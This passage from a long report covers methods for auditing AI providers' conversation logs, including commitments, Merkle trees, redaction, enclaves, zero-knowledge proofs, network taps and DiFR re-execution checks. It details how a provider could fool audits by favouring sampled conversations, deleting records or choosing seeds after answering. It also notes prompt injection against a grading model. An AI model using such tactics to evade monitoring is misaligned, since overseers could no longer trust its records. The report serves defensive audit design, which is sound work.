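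Under NoCherry, the provider can backdate its commitment only by corrupting every server on the auditor's list. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this and have not proved it. They suggest that an outside timestamping service could show that the commitment existed before the random value did. A large company could instead publish the 32-byte commitment in a newspaper, if everyone agreed to use a beacon value from the following day.

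### Refusing to reveal a selected record

The draw is useless if the provider can leave out the records it dislikes. NoCherry can't force the provider to hand anything over, but it shows which selected records are missing. Karamuk and colleagues recommend counting each missing record as failed, so a provider gains nothing by withholding a harmful conversation. The PCAOB has a similar rule for items an auditor can't examine.

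This rule needs adjustment for chat logs, because users delete conversations. If users erased 1% of the sampled conversations before the auditor saw them, counting those as harmful would add a percentage point to the measured rate, which would make the result meaningless when the true rate is 0.3%. Eastlake's approach is better here. The program can select spare records in a fixed order, and the auditor can use the next spare if the provider produces the user's signed deletion request. Without that request, the missing record counts as failed.

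A small sample can also discourage cheating if the penalty is large enough. Karamuk and colleagues consider a data holder that gains G from hiding one bad record and loses R if the sample exposes it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R). With a 10% sample, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain. If the holder can secretly draw five samples and submit one that misses the record, the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain, which no regulator could impose.

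### Ten billion conversations

NoCherry's list becomes too long for a large provider. At 67 bytes per record, a list of 10 billion conversations would take up 670 GB, and every server and auditor would need a copy. Karamuk and colleagues leave the solution, a *Merkle tree*, for future work. The software behind Certificate Transparency logs, described earlier, already builds such trees by combining fingerprints in pairs until only one remains.

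The last fingerprint, called the *root*, is 32 bytes long and depends on every word of the 10 billion conversations. The provider registers only the root, the number of records, and the rules for the draw.

When the random value selects record number 6,203,118,447, the provider reveals that conversation, its salt, and the other fingerprints the auditor needs to recompute the root. The record's number determines the order in which the auditor joins each pair of fingerprints, so the provider can't substitute another record.

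Each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, and 2³³ is less than 10 billion while 2³⁴ is more, so the tree has 34 levels. With one fingerprint for each level, the proof for one record is

34 × 32 = 1,088 bytes

which is shorter than most chatbot answers.

| For 10 billion records | Full list, as in NoCherry | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Size of what the provider registers | 670 GB | 32 bytes, plus the number of records and the rules |
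| Proof for one sampled record | None beyond the salt | 1,088 bytes |
| Proofs for a sample of 10,000 | None beyond the salts | 10.9 MB, or about 6 MB without repeated fingerprints |
| Can the auditor search all the fingerprints? | Yes | No |

The tree only works with batch mode, where the auditor can calculate the selected record numbers from the seed and the total. In per-item mode, the auditor would need all 10 billion fingerprints to know which ones fell below the threshold. Without them, the auditor couldn't tell if the provider left out a selected record.

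A provider could build the tree without much difficulty. At the speed of the NoCherry laptop, 10 billion salted fingerprints would take about five and a half hours. Reading and hashing the text would take longer, roughly three days if the average conversation is 10 kilobytes. A provider with thousands of servers could hash each conversation when it ends, with little added load.

If a root had been registered before the sample was selected, the replacements OpenAI made in the news publishers' sample would have been detectable, because OpenAI could not have produced a valid proof connecting a replacement conversation to the root at the missing conversation's position.

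### Hiding names without breaking the check

NoCherry checks whole records, so if the provider removes a patient's name from a conversation, the text no longer matches its fingerprint and the record fails the check. Hardly any provider will hand over chats with the names left in, so the commitment has to allow for redaction.

The provider can hide part of a record and still let the auditor check the rest by committing to each field separately. Suppose a record has six fields: account name, time, model version, the user's message, the answer and any tool calls. The provider gives each field its own salt and fingerprint, then hashes the six fingerprints together to get the record's fingerprint, which goes into the tree. To hide the account name, the provider reveals the other five fields with their salts, but only the fingerprint of the account name. The auditor hashes the five visible fields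 with their salts, combines the results with the sixth fingerprint, and should get the same fingerprint for the record. If the provider had changed a word of the answer after committing to it, the fingerprints would not match.

Each field needs its own salt. If all the fields in a record shared one salt, the auditor would receive it with the visible fields and could use it to check guesses at the hidden name. The laptop used in NoCherry could test a million names in about two seconds.

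Names also turn up in the middle of a message, as in "Dr Lindqvist told me to stop taking it". The provider has to split such a message into pieces before it commits, because it can't separate a name from a fingerprint that covers the whole sentence. If the provider relies on software to find the names first, the software will miss some, and the provider will have to withhold entire messages later. It is safer to treat every word as a separate piece. A 2,000-word conversation then has 2,000 salts, or 64 KB in total, and a sample of 10,000 such conversations has 640 MB, which is clumsy but manageable.

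The auditor can see where each redaction is and count them, so excessive redaction is visible, but the auditor can't tell whether a hidden word was a name or the dose of a drug. A neutral reviewer could check by uncovering a random sample of the redactions. If 1% of the redactions were improper, checking 299 chosen at random would give the reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The provider should also commit to its redaction software before the conversations are drawn. Otherwise, it could redact the conversations that embarrass it most heavily.

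Separate fingerprints for each hidden word would also help when the first redacted version is unusable, as Magistrate Judge Wang found OpenAI's to be. The provider could restore some of the hidden words by releasing their salts, and the other side could check that each restored word was the original.

### Records that the provider never committed

A provider can satisfy all these checks with a list that doesn't match its traffic. For example, it could enter each harmless conversation twice with different salts, which would make the two fingerprints look unrelated. If all 10 billion entries were such pairs, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including both copies of at least one conversation.

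It could also leave conversations out, as the provider in the last section did when it deleted 100,000 harmful ones. Registering a new root every hour would make that harder, because the provider would have to decide what to delete before most complaints arrived. (Whether it can also treat the selected conversations differently depends on when it learns the selection, which is a separate problem.)

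Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the committed records, and that somebody else has to establish that those are the right ones. Election officials handle the same limit with a separate *compliance audit*, which checks whether the paper ballots are a trustworthy record of the votes. Rolling dice can give a fair sample of the ballots in the boxes, but that sample can't include a ballot that somebody removed before the officials wrote the manifest.

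## Can the provider treat sampled conversations differently from the rest?

If the provider can predict during a conversation that the auditor will later read it, the provider can use a better model or stricter filters for that conversation. Ordinary users then get worse treatment than the sample suggests, even if the list is complete, the draw is fair and every record in the sample is genuine.

Suppose the provider uses hash-threshold selection to pick one conversation in a thousand, with a seed it already knows. It can compute whether each conversation will be sampled as the conversation starts, and switch the sampled ones to a safer configuration that gives harmful answers in 0.2% of conversations instead of the usual 2%. Even if that configuration costs ten times as much to run, the provider's total bill rises by only 0.9%. The auditor measures a harm rate of 0.2%, and its checks don't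 reveal the switch, because the log is complete, the fingerprints match, and anyone who repeats the draw gets the same sample.

This could also happen by accident. An engineer might send the selected conversations to servers with extra logging, without realising that those servers run a newer version of the model.

A provider can also exploit cruder predictions. If it knows the dates of the audit period in advance, it can run stricter filters during that time, and a random draw from within the period won't reveal the change. If an auditor returns to the same accounts every quarter, the provider can filter those accounts more strictly. It is safer to choose the days and accounts at random after the year is over.

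### How internet carriers could favour measured traffic

Internet carriers have long had the same incentive. Their contracts limit how many packets (the small units in which data travels) they may lose or delay, and customers check this with tools such as ping, which sends test packets. In 2008, Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues pointed out in *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* that a carrier can hurry the test packets through while it slows down other traffic, such as Skype calls. They noted that test packets can also fare better by accident, as when a misconfigured router drops large packets but lets through the small ones that ping sends.

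Measuring ordinary packets instead doesn't help if the carrier knows which ones will be measured. In one established method, every router applies the same public hash function to each packet and reports on those that give a certain result. *Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements* (Argyraki, Maniatis and Singla, 2010) explains that a carrier's router can compute the hash before forwarding a packet and put the selected packets in a fast queue. The carrier's reports on those packets are then true, but its other packets don't get the same treatment.

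Goldberg and colleagues hide the selection from the carrier with a key that only the sender and receiver know. After sending a packet, the sender hashes it together with the key and records it as selected if the result falls below a threshold. The receiver makes the same calculation for each packet that arrives and acknowledges the selected ones. A selected packet that isn't acknowledged counts as a failure. Without the key, the carrier can't tell which packets are selected, so if it drops 1% of all packets, it will also drop about 1% of the selected ones.

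With about 7,500 selected packets, the sender can tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 99% reliability, however many packets it sent in total. It raises an alarm if more than about 53 acknowledgements are missing.

For AI traffic, a secret key works only if someone other than the provider selects the conversations. A hospital that uses a chatbot through its own software could record its staff's conversations and select one in a hundred with a key the provider never sees. But with a public chatbot, the provider keeps the records and applies the selection rule, so it would need the key. Argyraki and colleagues set aside the secret-key method because the carriers in their problem do the sampling themselves.

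### Selecting packets after they have gone

Argyraki and colleagues let the carriers do the sampling but make the selection depend on traffic that has not yet arrived. Each router follows these steps:

1. It forwards every packet as usual and keeps a short note of the packet's fingerprint, its path and the time.
2. It holds these notes for some tens of milliseconds, until a *marker* arrives on the same path. A marker is an ordinary packet whose hash happens to fall below a public threshold.
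3. It hashes each stored fingerprint together with the marker's fingerprint. It keeps the notes for which the result falls below a second threshold and deletes the others.
4. It reports when it saw the selected packets and the marker.

The next carrier's router applies the same calculation to the same marker, so it should report the same packets. If a carrier claims to have delivered a packet that it dropped, its neighbour's report will contradict it. The neighbour can test the link between them to work out who is lying.

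A carrier could try to beat this system by holding every packet until the marker arrives. Argyraki and colleagues estimated that this would take 25 MB of expensive fast memory for each 10-gigabit connection. Holding the packets would also delay all the carrier's traffic by about ten milliseconds, roughly ten times the delay a properly working router adds. A carrier could instead drop the markers, but because it must report on every marker, it would have to admit the loss or contradict its neighbour.

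The design assumes that carriers don't create or alter packets. An AI provider could easily open accounts and write its own conversations, so an auditor shouldn't use later traffic to choose which conversations to sample. A randomness beacon can supply the unpredictable value instead.

### A timeline for AI traffic

A provider can apply the same principle by serving conversations first, committing to them every hour, and learning only later which ones were selected. The table follows one conversation that took place on March 3, with the sample drawn on April 1.

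| Time | Event | What the provider knows | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 14:05–14:20 | It serves the conversation | The user, the questions and the sampling rate | Treat all conversations better, but not just the selected ones |
| 14:20 | It logs the record | Also the answers, and whether its own classifier flags them | Delete or rewrite the record |
| 15:00 | It commits to the hour's records | The same | Withhold or redact the record, but not change it undetected |
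| April 1, noon | The beacon publishes the random value | Which records the draw selects | The same, but the auditor can see what is missing |

The provider does not learn which conversations were sampled until four weeks after the user read the answer, which is too late to change that answer. However, it has 40 minutes between logging a conversation and committing to it, and could delete a harmful record in that time, so the auditor also needs probes or receipts. Committing every five minutes would leave less time for deletion, but would not change how the provider treats sampled conversations.

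A provider can't hold chatbot conversations until the selection is known, as the carrier did with its traffic, because users won't wait that long for an answer. But some business customers submit large jobs overnight, and if the sample were drawn hourly, the provider could hold those jobs until after the draw. It would gain nothing by doing so if the commitment had to cover the answer as well as the question, because it would have to produce the answer before committing to it.

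If the auditor draws accounts on April 1 and then follows them until June, the provider knows from April 1 which accounts were sampled and can treat them better than the rest. The auditor should use only the conversations those accounts had before the draw.

### Agent sessions that last for days

Long agent sessions cause the same problem. Suppose a coding agent works on one task for 30 hours. If the provider commits to the session only at the end, it has more than a day to rewrite the early part.

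If the provider instead commits to each hour's segment, and the auditor draws from the segments straight away, the provider may learn in the fourth hour that the auditor has picked this session. It can then supervise the agent more closely for the remaining 26 hours, so an auditor who reads the whole session will mostly see how the agent behaves under that closer supervision. A long session is also more likely to be sampled than a short one. If the draw selects one segment in a thousand, a 30-hour session has about a 3% chance of being sampled.

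The auditor can avoid both problems by separating the commitment from the draw. The provider commits to each segment every hour, but the auditor draws whole sessions, and only after they have ended. Each segment should contain the session's number and the fingerprint of the previous segment, so that the provider can't remove one from the middle. Sessions still running on April 1 go into the next draw. To stop a provider from keeping a troublesome session open indefinitely, the auditor can set a limit of, say, seven days, after which any further work counts as a new session.

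The disadvantage is the delay, because the auditor could miss a dangerous failure on March 3 until April. The auditor could draw ordinary chats daily and keep the monthly draw for agents, as long as messages a user adds to a chat after its draw count as a new record.

### What researchers found in Twitter's free feeds

Few providers follow such a timeline, so an auditor may have to check for special treatment by comparing the sample with other evidence from the same service. Researchers had an unusually good chance to do this with Twitter (now X). Its free Streaming API let anyone collect tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or users, up to 1% of all tweets. If more matched, Twitter returned only some of them and didn't say how it chose. Twitter also sold the Firehose, a feed of every public tweet.

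*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared tweets about Syria collected from both feeds with identical search terms between December 14, 2011 and January 10, 2012. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the free feed returned 528,592. On an average day the free feed contained 43.5% of the matching tweets, and its coverage fell when activity rose, which is when researchers would most want the data.

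The free feed was also less representative than a random sample of the same size. The team drew 100 random samples from the Firehose for each of five days, and these ranked the most popular hashtags almost correctly. The free feed's ranking was sometimes negatively correlated with the true one. Tweets with a location tag made up 3.17% of the free feed but only 1.45% of the Firehose. Morstatter and colleagues attribute this to their search by place, which seems to have returned nearly every tagged tweet from the area, while Twitter provided only some of the other tweets.

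A follow-up, *When is it Biased?* (2014), examined another free feed, the Sample API, which took no search terms. It compared this feed with the Firehose, found that it was a random sample, and proposed using it to spot periods when the Streaming API was biased. Researchers could then check the Streaming API without paying for the Firehose.

A test like this can show whether a sample is representative, but not whether anyone could have predicted it. If a company selected every hundredth message, the sample could look like a random one, but the company would know which message would be selected next. This hardly matters on a service that only passes on what people write. But an AI provider writes half of every conversation, so it can change its replies in the conversations it expects the auditor to read.

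### Comparing sampled answers with what ordinary accounts get

Auditors of AI systems have no equivalent of the Firehose, but they can generate their own traffic by asking the system the same questions through ordinary accounts. They then need to decide whether the two sets of answers came from the same system, which is difficult because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for a similar problem. Many companies sell access to Meta's open Llama models, and a company can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Customers may not know, and the answers may get worse. The researchers collected several answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and from the company's version. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same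 text, and calculated

difference = (average match within set A) + (average match within set B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If the same model produced both sets, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the difference in similarity is close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the difference each time.

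In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test caught quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, from nine companies. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its versions passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no company knew of the work before publication.

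The test is weaker at telling closely related models apart. It caught every swap between unrelated models, but it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. A provider that favours sampled conversations would probably answer them with a model closely related to its usual one, so the auditor should use many more than 25 prompts.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers had no access to the models themselves, so they used answers from the official service as the reference, as an auditor of a closed model would also have to do. They tested eight model configurations from three services, using maths problems, science questions and two sets of prompts designed to get round safeguards. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official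 ones on both maths and science. The results broadly agreed with those of LLMmap, a separate tool that identifies a model from its answers.

The sample contains only one answer to each question, so an auditor has to adapt the test. One way is to take 500 sampled conversations that each consist of a single question and answer, and send each question ten more times through ordinary accounts. The auditor then ranks the 11 answers to each question by how well each matches the other ten. If the provider treats sampled conversations like the rest, the sampled answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11, so its average rank over the 500 questions should be close to 6. Chance typically moves that average by only about 0.14, so an average of 6.5 would be strong evidence of a difference.

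The difference may have an innocent cause. The provider may have updated the model between the original conversation and the auditor's test, so the auditor should use conversations from the last few days before the draw. Answers can also depend on the user's country, subscription and saved preferences, or on an experiment the provider is running on some accounts. The auditor should match these where possible, and compare the ordinary accounts with one another to see how much their answers vary. These accounts must also look like they belong to real users, or the provider can give them the same special treatment as the sample.

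*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a service can pass the test without being faithful, because the test covers only the answers it compares. Gao and colleagues found that coding and general chat prompts exposed more altered models than requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph did. The auditor should therefore choose questions on the subject of the audit, including some that the filters only sometimes block.

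## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs stand in for access to the logs?

The methods described so far eventually require the auditor to read real conversations, and users' privacy is the provider's best reason for refusing. Two technologies could give the auditor a harm rate without showing them any text. One is a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a processor in which an agreed program analyzes the conversations and outputs only the result. The other is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the provider do the calculation itself and prove that it did so correctly.

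### How an enclave works

The operator of an enclave cannot read or alter what runs inside it, because the processor blocks the machine's operating system and administrators from accessing the enclave's memory. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares the hash in this signed statement, called an *attestation*, with the hash of the program they reviewed, and the two will differ if the provider has changed even one line.

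*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestable audits, in which an auditor runs safety tests inside a secure hardware enclave. Outsiders can then confirm which model was tested and under what conditions, and that nobody altered the scores.

### An auditor in a box

A 2026 design called an *auditor in a box* uses an enclave to examine private records for two parties who don't trust each other. An open language model inside the enclave reads the records. For stored conversations, the design works like this:

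1. The two parties write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the calculation and the outputs. A step can be a piece of Python code or an instruction to a named language model. Both parties sign the exact text.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the encryption key along with its attestation. The decryption key never leaves the enclave in readable form, and only the same program on the same chip can recover it.
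3. As conversations take place, the provider encrypts each record and stores only the encrypted version.
4. When someone submits a question, the enclave checks it against the plan and rejects it if it is out of scope. Otherwise, it decrypts the records, runs the agreed steps and releases the agreed output.

The signatures matter because a program that searches for bioweapon recipes would search for users' political views just as well if someone changed the description of what to look for.

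The last step can be ordinary code that outputs only yes or no. An auditor who asked every week whether the harm rate was below 0.5% would receive 52 bits a year, about as much data as a six-letter word. The prototype's worked example is less strict, reporting the percentage of a user's conversations that are about work and withholding any group smaller than three. In an audit of rare failures, a minimum group size like that could withhold the number the auditor wants.

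The provider also learns from a plan what the auditor will measure, so it should have to commit to the encrypted records before the two sides discuss the plan.

The designers also propose relaxing zero data retention. Under the usual terms, a provider can check each request only as it arrives, so it can't notice a series of innocent-looking questions that are dangerous together. Under the relaxed terms, the provider keeps encrypted records that only the enclave can open, and the customer signs the plan that limits what anyone may ask of them. The designers admit that this is no longer zero retention, since the logs exist and poor security could expose them.

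Checking the excluded traffic inside an enclave would give auditors some information about traffic they otherwise couldn't examine. In the earlier example, the measured harm rate was 0.3%, but a fifth of traffic was excluded, so the overall rate could be as high as 20.24%. If an enclave confirmed that the rate in the excluded fifth was below 1%, the upper bound would fall to 0.44%. But some customers choose zero retention because they aren't allowed to let anyone store their data, and encrypting it may not change that.

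### When the model in the box is wrong

The model will sometimes flag a harmless record, so the designers give the flagged party a limited time to appeal. The party can correct a small error in the data, such as a misspelling, and have the model check the record again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would clear the record, for example by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is an internal product name. Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under signed instructions. A public log records every attempt, including repeated small edits made to get a record past the model.

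The designers argue that appeals make it safe to use a more sensitive model, but appeals also bias the estimated rate of harmful conversations, because a provider will challenge false alarms but has no reason to report harmful conversations the model missed. Suppose 30 of 10,000 sampled conversations are harmful, a true rate of 0.30%, and the model flags 24 of them plus 10 harmless ones. The estimate is 0.34% before appeals and 0.24% after the provider clears the 10 false alarms. To correct for this, the auditor could mix in conversations already known to be harmful and measure how many the model misses.

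A record can also contain text that manipulates the model reading it (*prompt injection*). Because the model is open, a dishonest party can test wording on its own copy until it finds some that works. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models when the plan runs, and letting each party add a secret filter that looks for injections. Auditors should expect some injections in chat logs even from an honest provider, since users regularly try to get chatbots to ignore their instructions.

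### Weaknesses of the prototype and of enclaves

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but its designers warn against using it for real work. Anyone can sign in to the public demonstration as both parties and read both sides' data. Plans and data may disappear when the enclave restarts. No motivated attacker has tried to break the prototype.

Software running on the same machine as an enclave may be able to infer its secrets from timing or memory use, and flaws in the processor's design can leak protected data. Someone with physical access can tamper with the hardware, and the provider may own the machine. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge attestations. Renting the enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the result would make tampering harder.

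Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Naci Cankaya rejects relying on enclaves for treaties between rival states. He points out that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Such sabotage is a reasonable worry for governments, but a much smaller one for an auditor checking whether a company understated its harm rate.

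### Proving a calculation without showing the data

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can convince anyone that a program run on certain data gives a certain result, without revealing the data. In a traffic audit, the program would grade the conversations in the provider's records and calculate the rate of harmful ones. The records would stay secret, but the proof would show that they match a commitment the provider had made public.

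*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that applies this idea to a model's training. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example and uses public randomness to fix the order in which the examples are used. The developer then trains the model, proves that each step was carried out correctly, and commits to the final weights (the numbers that make up the model). An auditor can later send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

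The costs were modest, but so were the models, which were small image classifiers and a film recommender.

| Audit | Material | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? (to within 5 percentage points) | 600 random samples | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 point | 14,979 random samples | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a rights holder's work? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
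| How would recommendations change under different training? | Two proved training runs | $8,456 |

The developer does nearly all the computation. For the largest image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

Proofs for language models take far longer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Another, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Repeating both steps for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take 41 days.

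An auditor who only wants to grade conversations can avoid most of that computation. A model writes one token at a time, but it can read a finished conversation in a single pass. Cankaya notes that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens on one A100 chip. At that speed, 100 A100s could produce the proofs for a sample of 10,000 conversations in about a day, or two days if they had to repeat the commitment step each time. The grading model would have to give its verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

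This explains why recent sources disagree about whether such proofs are practical. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters, which is true for a provider proving every answer it serves. Cankaya thinks they may already be practical for random samples, because a few hundred to a few thousand checks are enough to be statistically useful. He adds that zkLLM's proving time grows roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large takes about twice as long. Proofs of training are further from practical use. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes researchers as still starting to build prototypes and trying to get beyond toy examples.

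### Interactive proofs about distributions

Another line of research assumes that the auditor can draw a few records from the real traffic and question the provider, which knows all the traffic but may lie about it.

*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes a result that Herman and Rothblum published in 2022. Suppose conversations fall into N possible kinds, and the auditor wants to know how many kinds occur or how evenly the traffic is spread among them. Alone, the auditor needs roughly N samples. With an untrusted provider's help, about √N are enough, and the two sides exchange only two messages. For a million kinds, the auditor would need about a thousand samples instead of about a million, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

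Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, note that the existing protocols reveal a lot about the provider's data, and that for some properties the auditor still needs at least about √N samples, where N is the number of kinds. One such property is that every kind is equally common. If a provider claims this, the auditor already knows what an honest provider would answer and could write those answers themselves. If a protocol needed fewer samples, the auditor could therefore run it alone and test the claim with fewer than about √N samples, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

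Canonne and colleagues found that the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, is much easier to verify. The auditor needs only a fixed number of samples, however large N is. The auditor accepts a true claim at least two-thirds of the time and a false one at most one-third of the time, and repeating the procedure makes both kinds of error rarer.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) extends this research to testing AI models. But so far, the results described here offer little to someone who wants a harm rate, because an ordinary random sample already gives a good estimate regardless of N. These results also assume that the auditor has samples of the real traffic. Canonne and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a dataset buyer to get many such samples, and an AI auditor has the same trouble getting independent conversations.

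### A valid proof about the wrong data

The provider that deleted half of the harmful conversations from its March log could encrypt the remaining 9.9 million records and send them to an enclave. The enclave would correctly compute a harm rate of 1.01% from those records and issue a valid attestation. The provider could also commit to the same records and produce a valid zero-knowledge proof of that figure. In an interactive proof, it could draw the auditor's supposedly independent samples from the edited log.

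Each method establishes that a calculation on the supplied data is correct, but not that the data is the real traffic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data as one of ZkAudit's two major limitations. A working auditor in a box shows what is happening inside its pipeline, but not that nothing is happening elsewhere, as its designers acknowledge. They suggest giving someone from an organisation such as METR access to the provider's systems to set up the pipeline and return regularly to check that it is still connected to the live service.

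### A gateway that records every conversation

A more automatic solution records traffic before the provider can edit it. An *attested gateway* would be a small program in an enclave that every request had to pass through to reach the model. It would number each request, forward it, and cryptographically commit to both the request and the answer before passing the answer to the user. If the provider later deleted a record, its number and commitment would remain.

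All traffic would have to pass through the gateway. A user's app could check the gateway's attestation and encrypt messages so that only the gateway could read them, but, as with receipts, the provider usually supplies the app. A business customer could make this check with its own software. The provider could still route everyone else's traffic around the gateway, and the auditor's own test conversations might never take that route.

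The gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it. If an agent runs code or searches the web from a server behind the gateway, the log will contain the user's request and the final answer but may omit the steps in between.

### Network taps and random challenges

Cankaya proposes recording traffic on the cables themselves. He designed his system for an agreement between rival states, in which one side (the verifier) checks how the other uses its AI hardware. In a traffic audit, the AI company would be the party inspected.

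An optical splitter copies everything that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A simple device called a *network tap* hashes the copied data without interpreting it, and only the hashes leave the building. The provider monitors the tap's outgoing line and recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else. The provider also keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of which hashes belong to which conversation.

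Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The provider feeds the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model and examines the result for violations. The room releases a verdict only if the systems agree. The provider fails the check if it can't supply data that matches a hash.

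With this design, the provider can't omit from the record any conversation that passed through a tapped cable. It could still add invented conversations, but it would have to send them through the monitored servers, so doubling its apparent traffic would take substantial computing power.

The scheme works only if traffic has no other way in or out. Cankaya's plan requires guards, cabling inspections, and sensors for radio and sound signals. He aims to keep any hidden channel below kilobits per second rather than block every possible signal, which is much harder. A thousand bits per second could carry the text of roughly one conversation at the speed a chatbot writes it, far too little to run a secret mass service. But if the provider also has servers in a building without taps, the verifier learns nothing about the traffic there.

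Some of the parts are in everyday use. Frankfurt's stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. The complete system is a proposal, and Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links in AI data centres. Verifiers also need an agreed way to tell cheating from a fault, since a stray bit flip can also make a hash check fail. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Even that would be expensive for one audit of medical advice, but more reasonable if many auditors shared the taps.

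### Did the model really write the logged answer?

If the provider has no gateway or taps and writes its own logs, it could give a user a dangerous answer and log a harmless one. A later commitment would protect the false version. The auditor can test for this by *re-execution*, which means running the logged question through a trusted copy of the model and checking whether it would have produced the logged answer.

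At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds some randomness before choosing one. An auditor who knows the *seed* that determined the random numbers can repeat the choice. But the repeated output rarely matches the original perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers turned off the randomness, ran the same question through a large model 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers.

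Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each logged token is from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Their method, Token-DiFR, gives every possible token i the value

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is the random number from the seed, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. The software picks the token with the highest z. The auditor subtracts the logged token's z from that highest value, so the result is zero if the two tokens match and grows as the logged token becomes less plausible. The auditor caps very large differences, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with honest runs on different hardware.

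The team tested the method on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. They measured how well it distinguished altered setups from honest ones when false alarms were limited to at most 1% of honest batches.

| What the provider changed | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Compressed the model to 4 bits per number, or used the wrong seed | About 100–500 |
| Compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits | About 1,000–5,000 |
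| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand, but unreliable for the 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware |

Honest runs matched the trusted copy on more than 98% of tokens. On mixed hardware, the basic method also missed a small sampling bug in the largest model. Using the same hardware as the provider solved both problems, and so did giving more weight to rare, large differences.

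A 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable for a first check, but an auditor who tests 1,000 honest batches should expect about ten false alarms. The auditor would need to rerun those batches on matching hardware before accusing anyone. Cankaya argues that providers could remove the rounding problem by recording details such as the hardware, software versions and number of requests processed together, which would let a verifier repeat the arithmetic exactly. He has shown this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

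The experiments tested changes to the whole system, not the rewriting of a single answer. A long rewritten answer should look much like one produced with the wrong seed, so a few hundred tokens would probably be enough to detect it. A one-line refusal might be too short to detect. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" would be even harder to detect, because an honest 300-token answer can also contain several small mismatches.

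A provider could also pass the test by choosing the seed after the model has answered the user. If the model answers a question dangerously half the time, the provider can rerun the question with new seeds until it gets a harmless answer, which takes two tries on average. It then logs that answer with its seed, and the trusted copy reproduces it. To prevent this, the user's app or an attested gateway should supply the seed with the question. The provider must also commit to everything else the model read, because it could otherwise pass by logging stricter hidden instructions than the ones it used.

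Karvonen and colleagues have a second method, Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations. It can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens and doesn't need the seed. But it can't show that the model wrote an answer, because a provider could write any text, run the model over it, and save the snapshots.

Both methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. For those, re-execution would have to happen in an enclave or a sealed room like Cankaya's. The team has not tested its methods with *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

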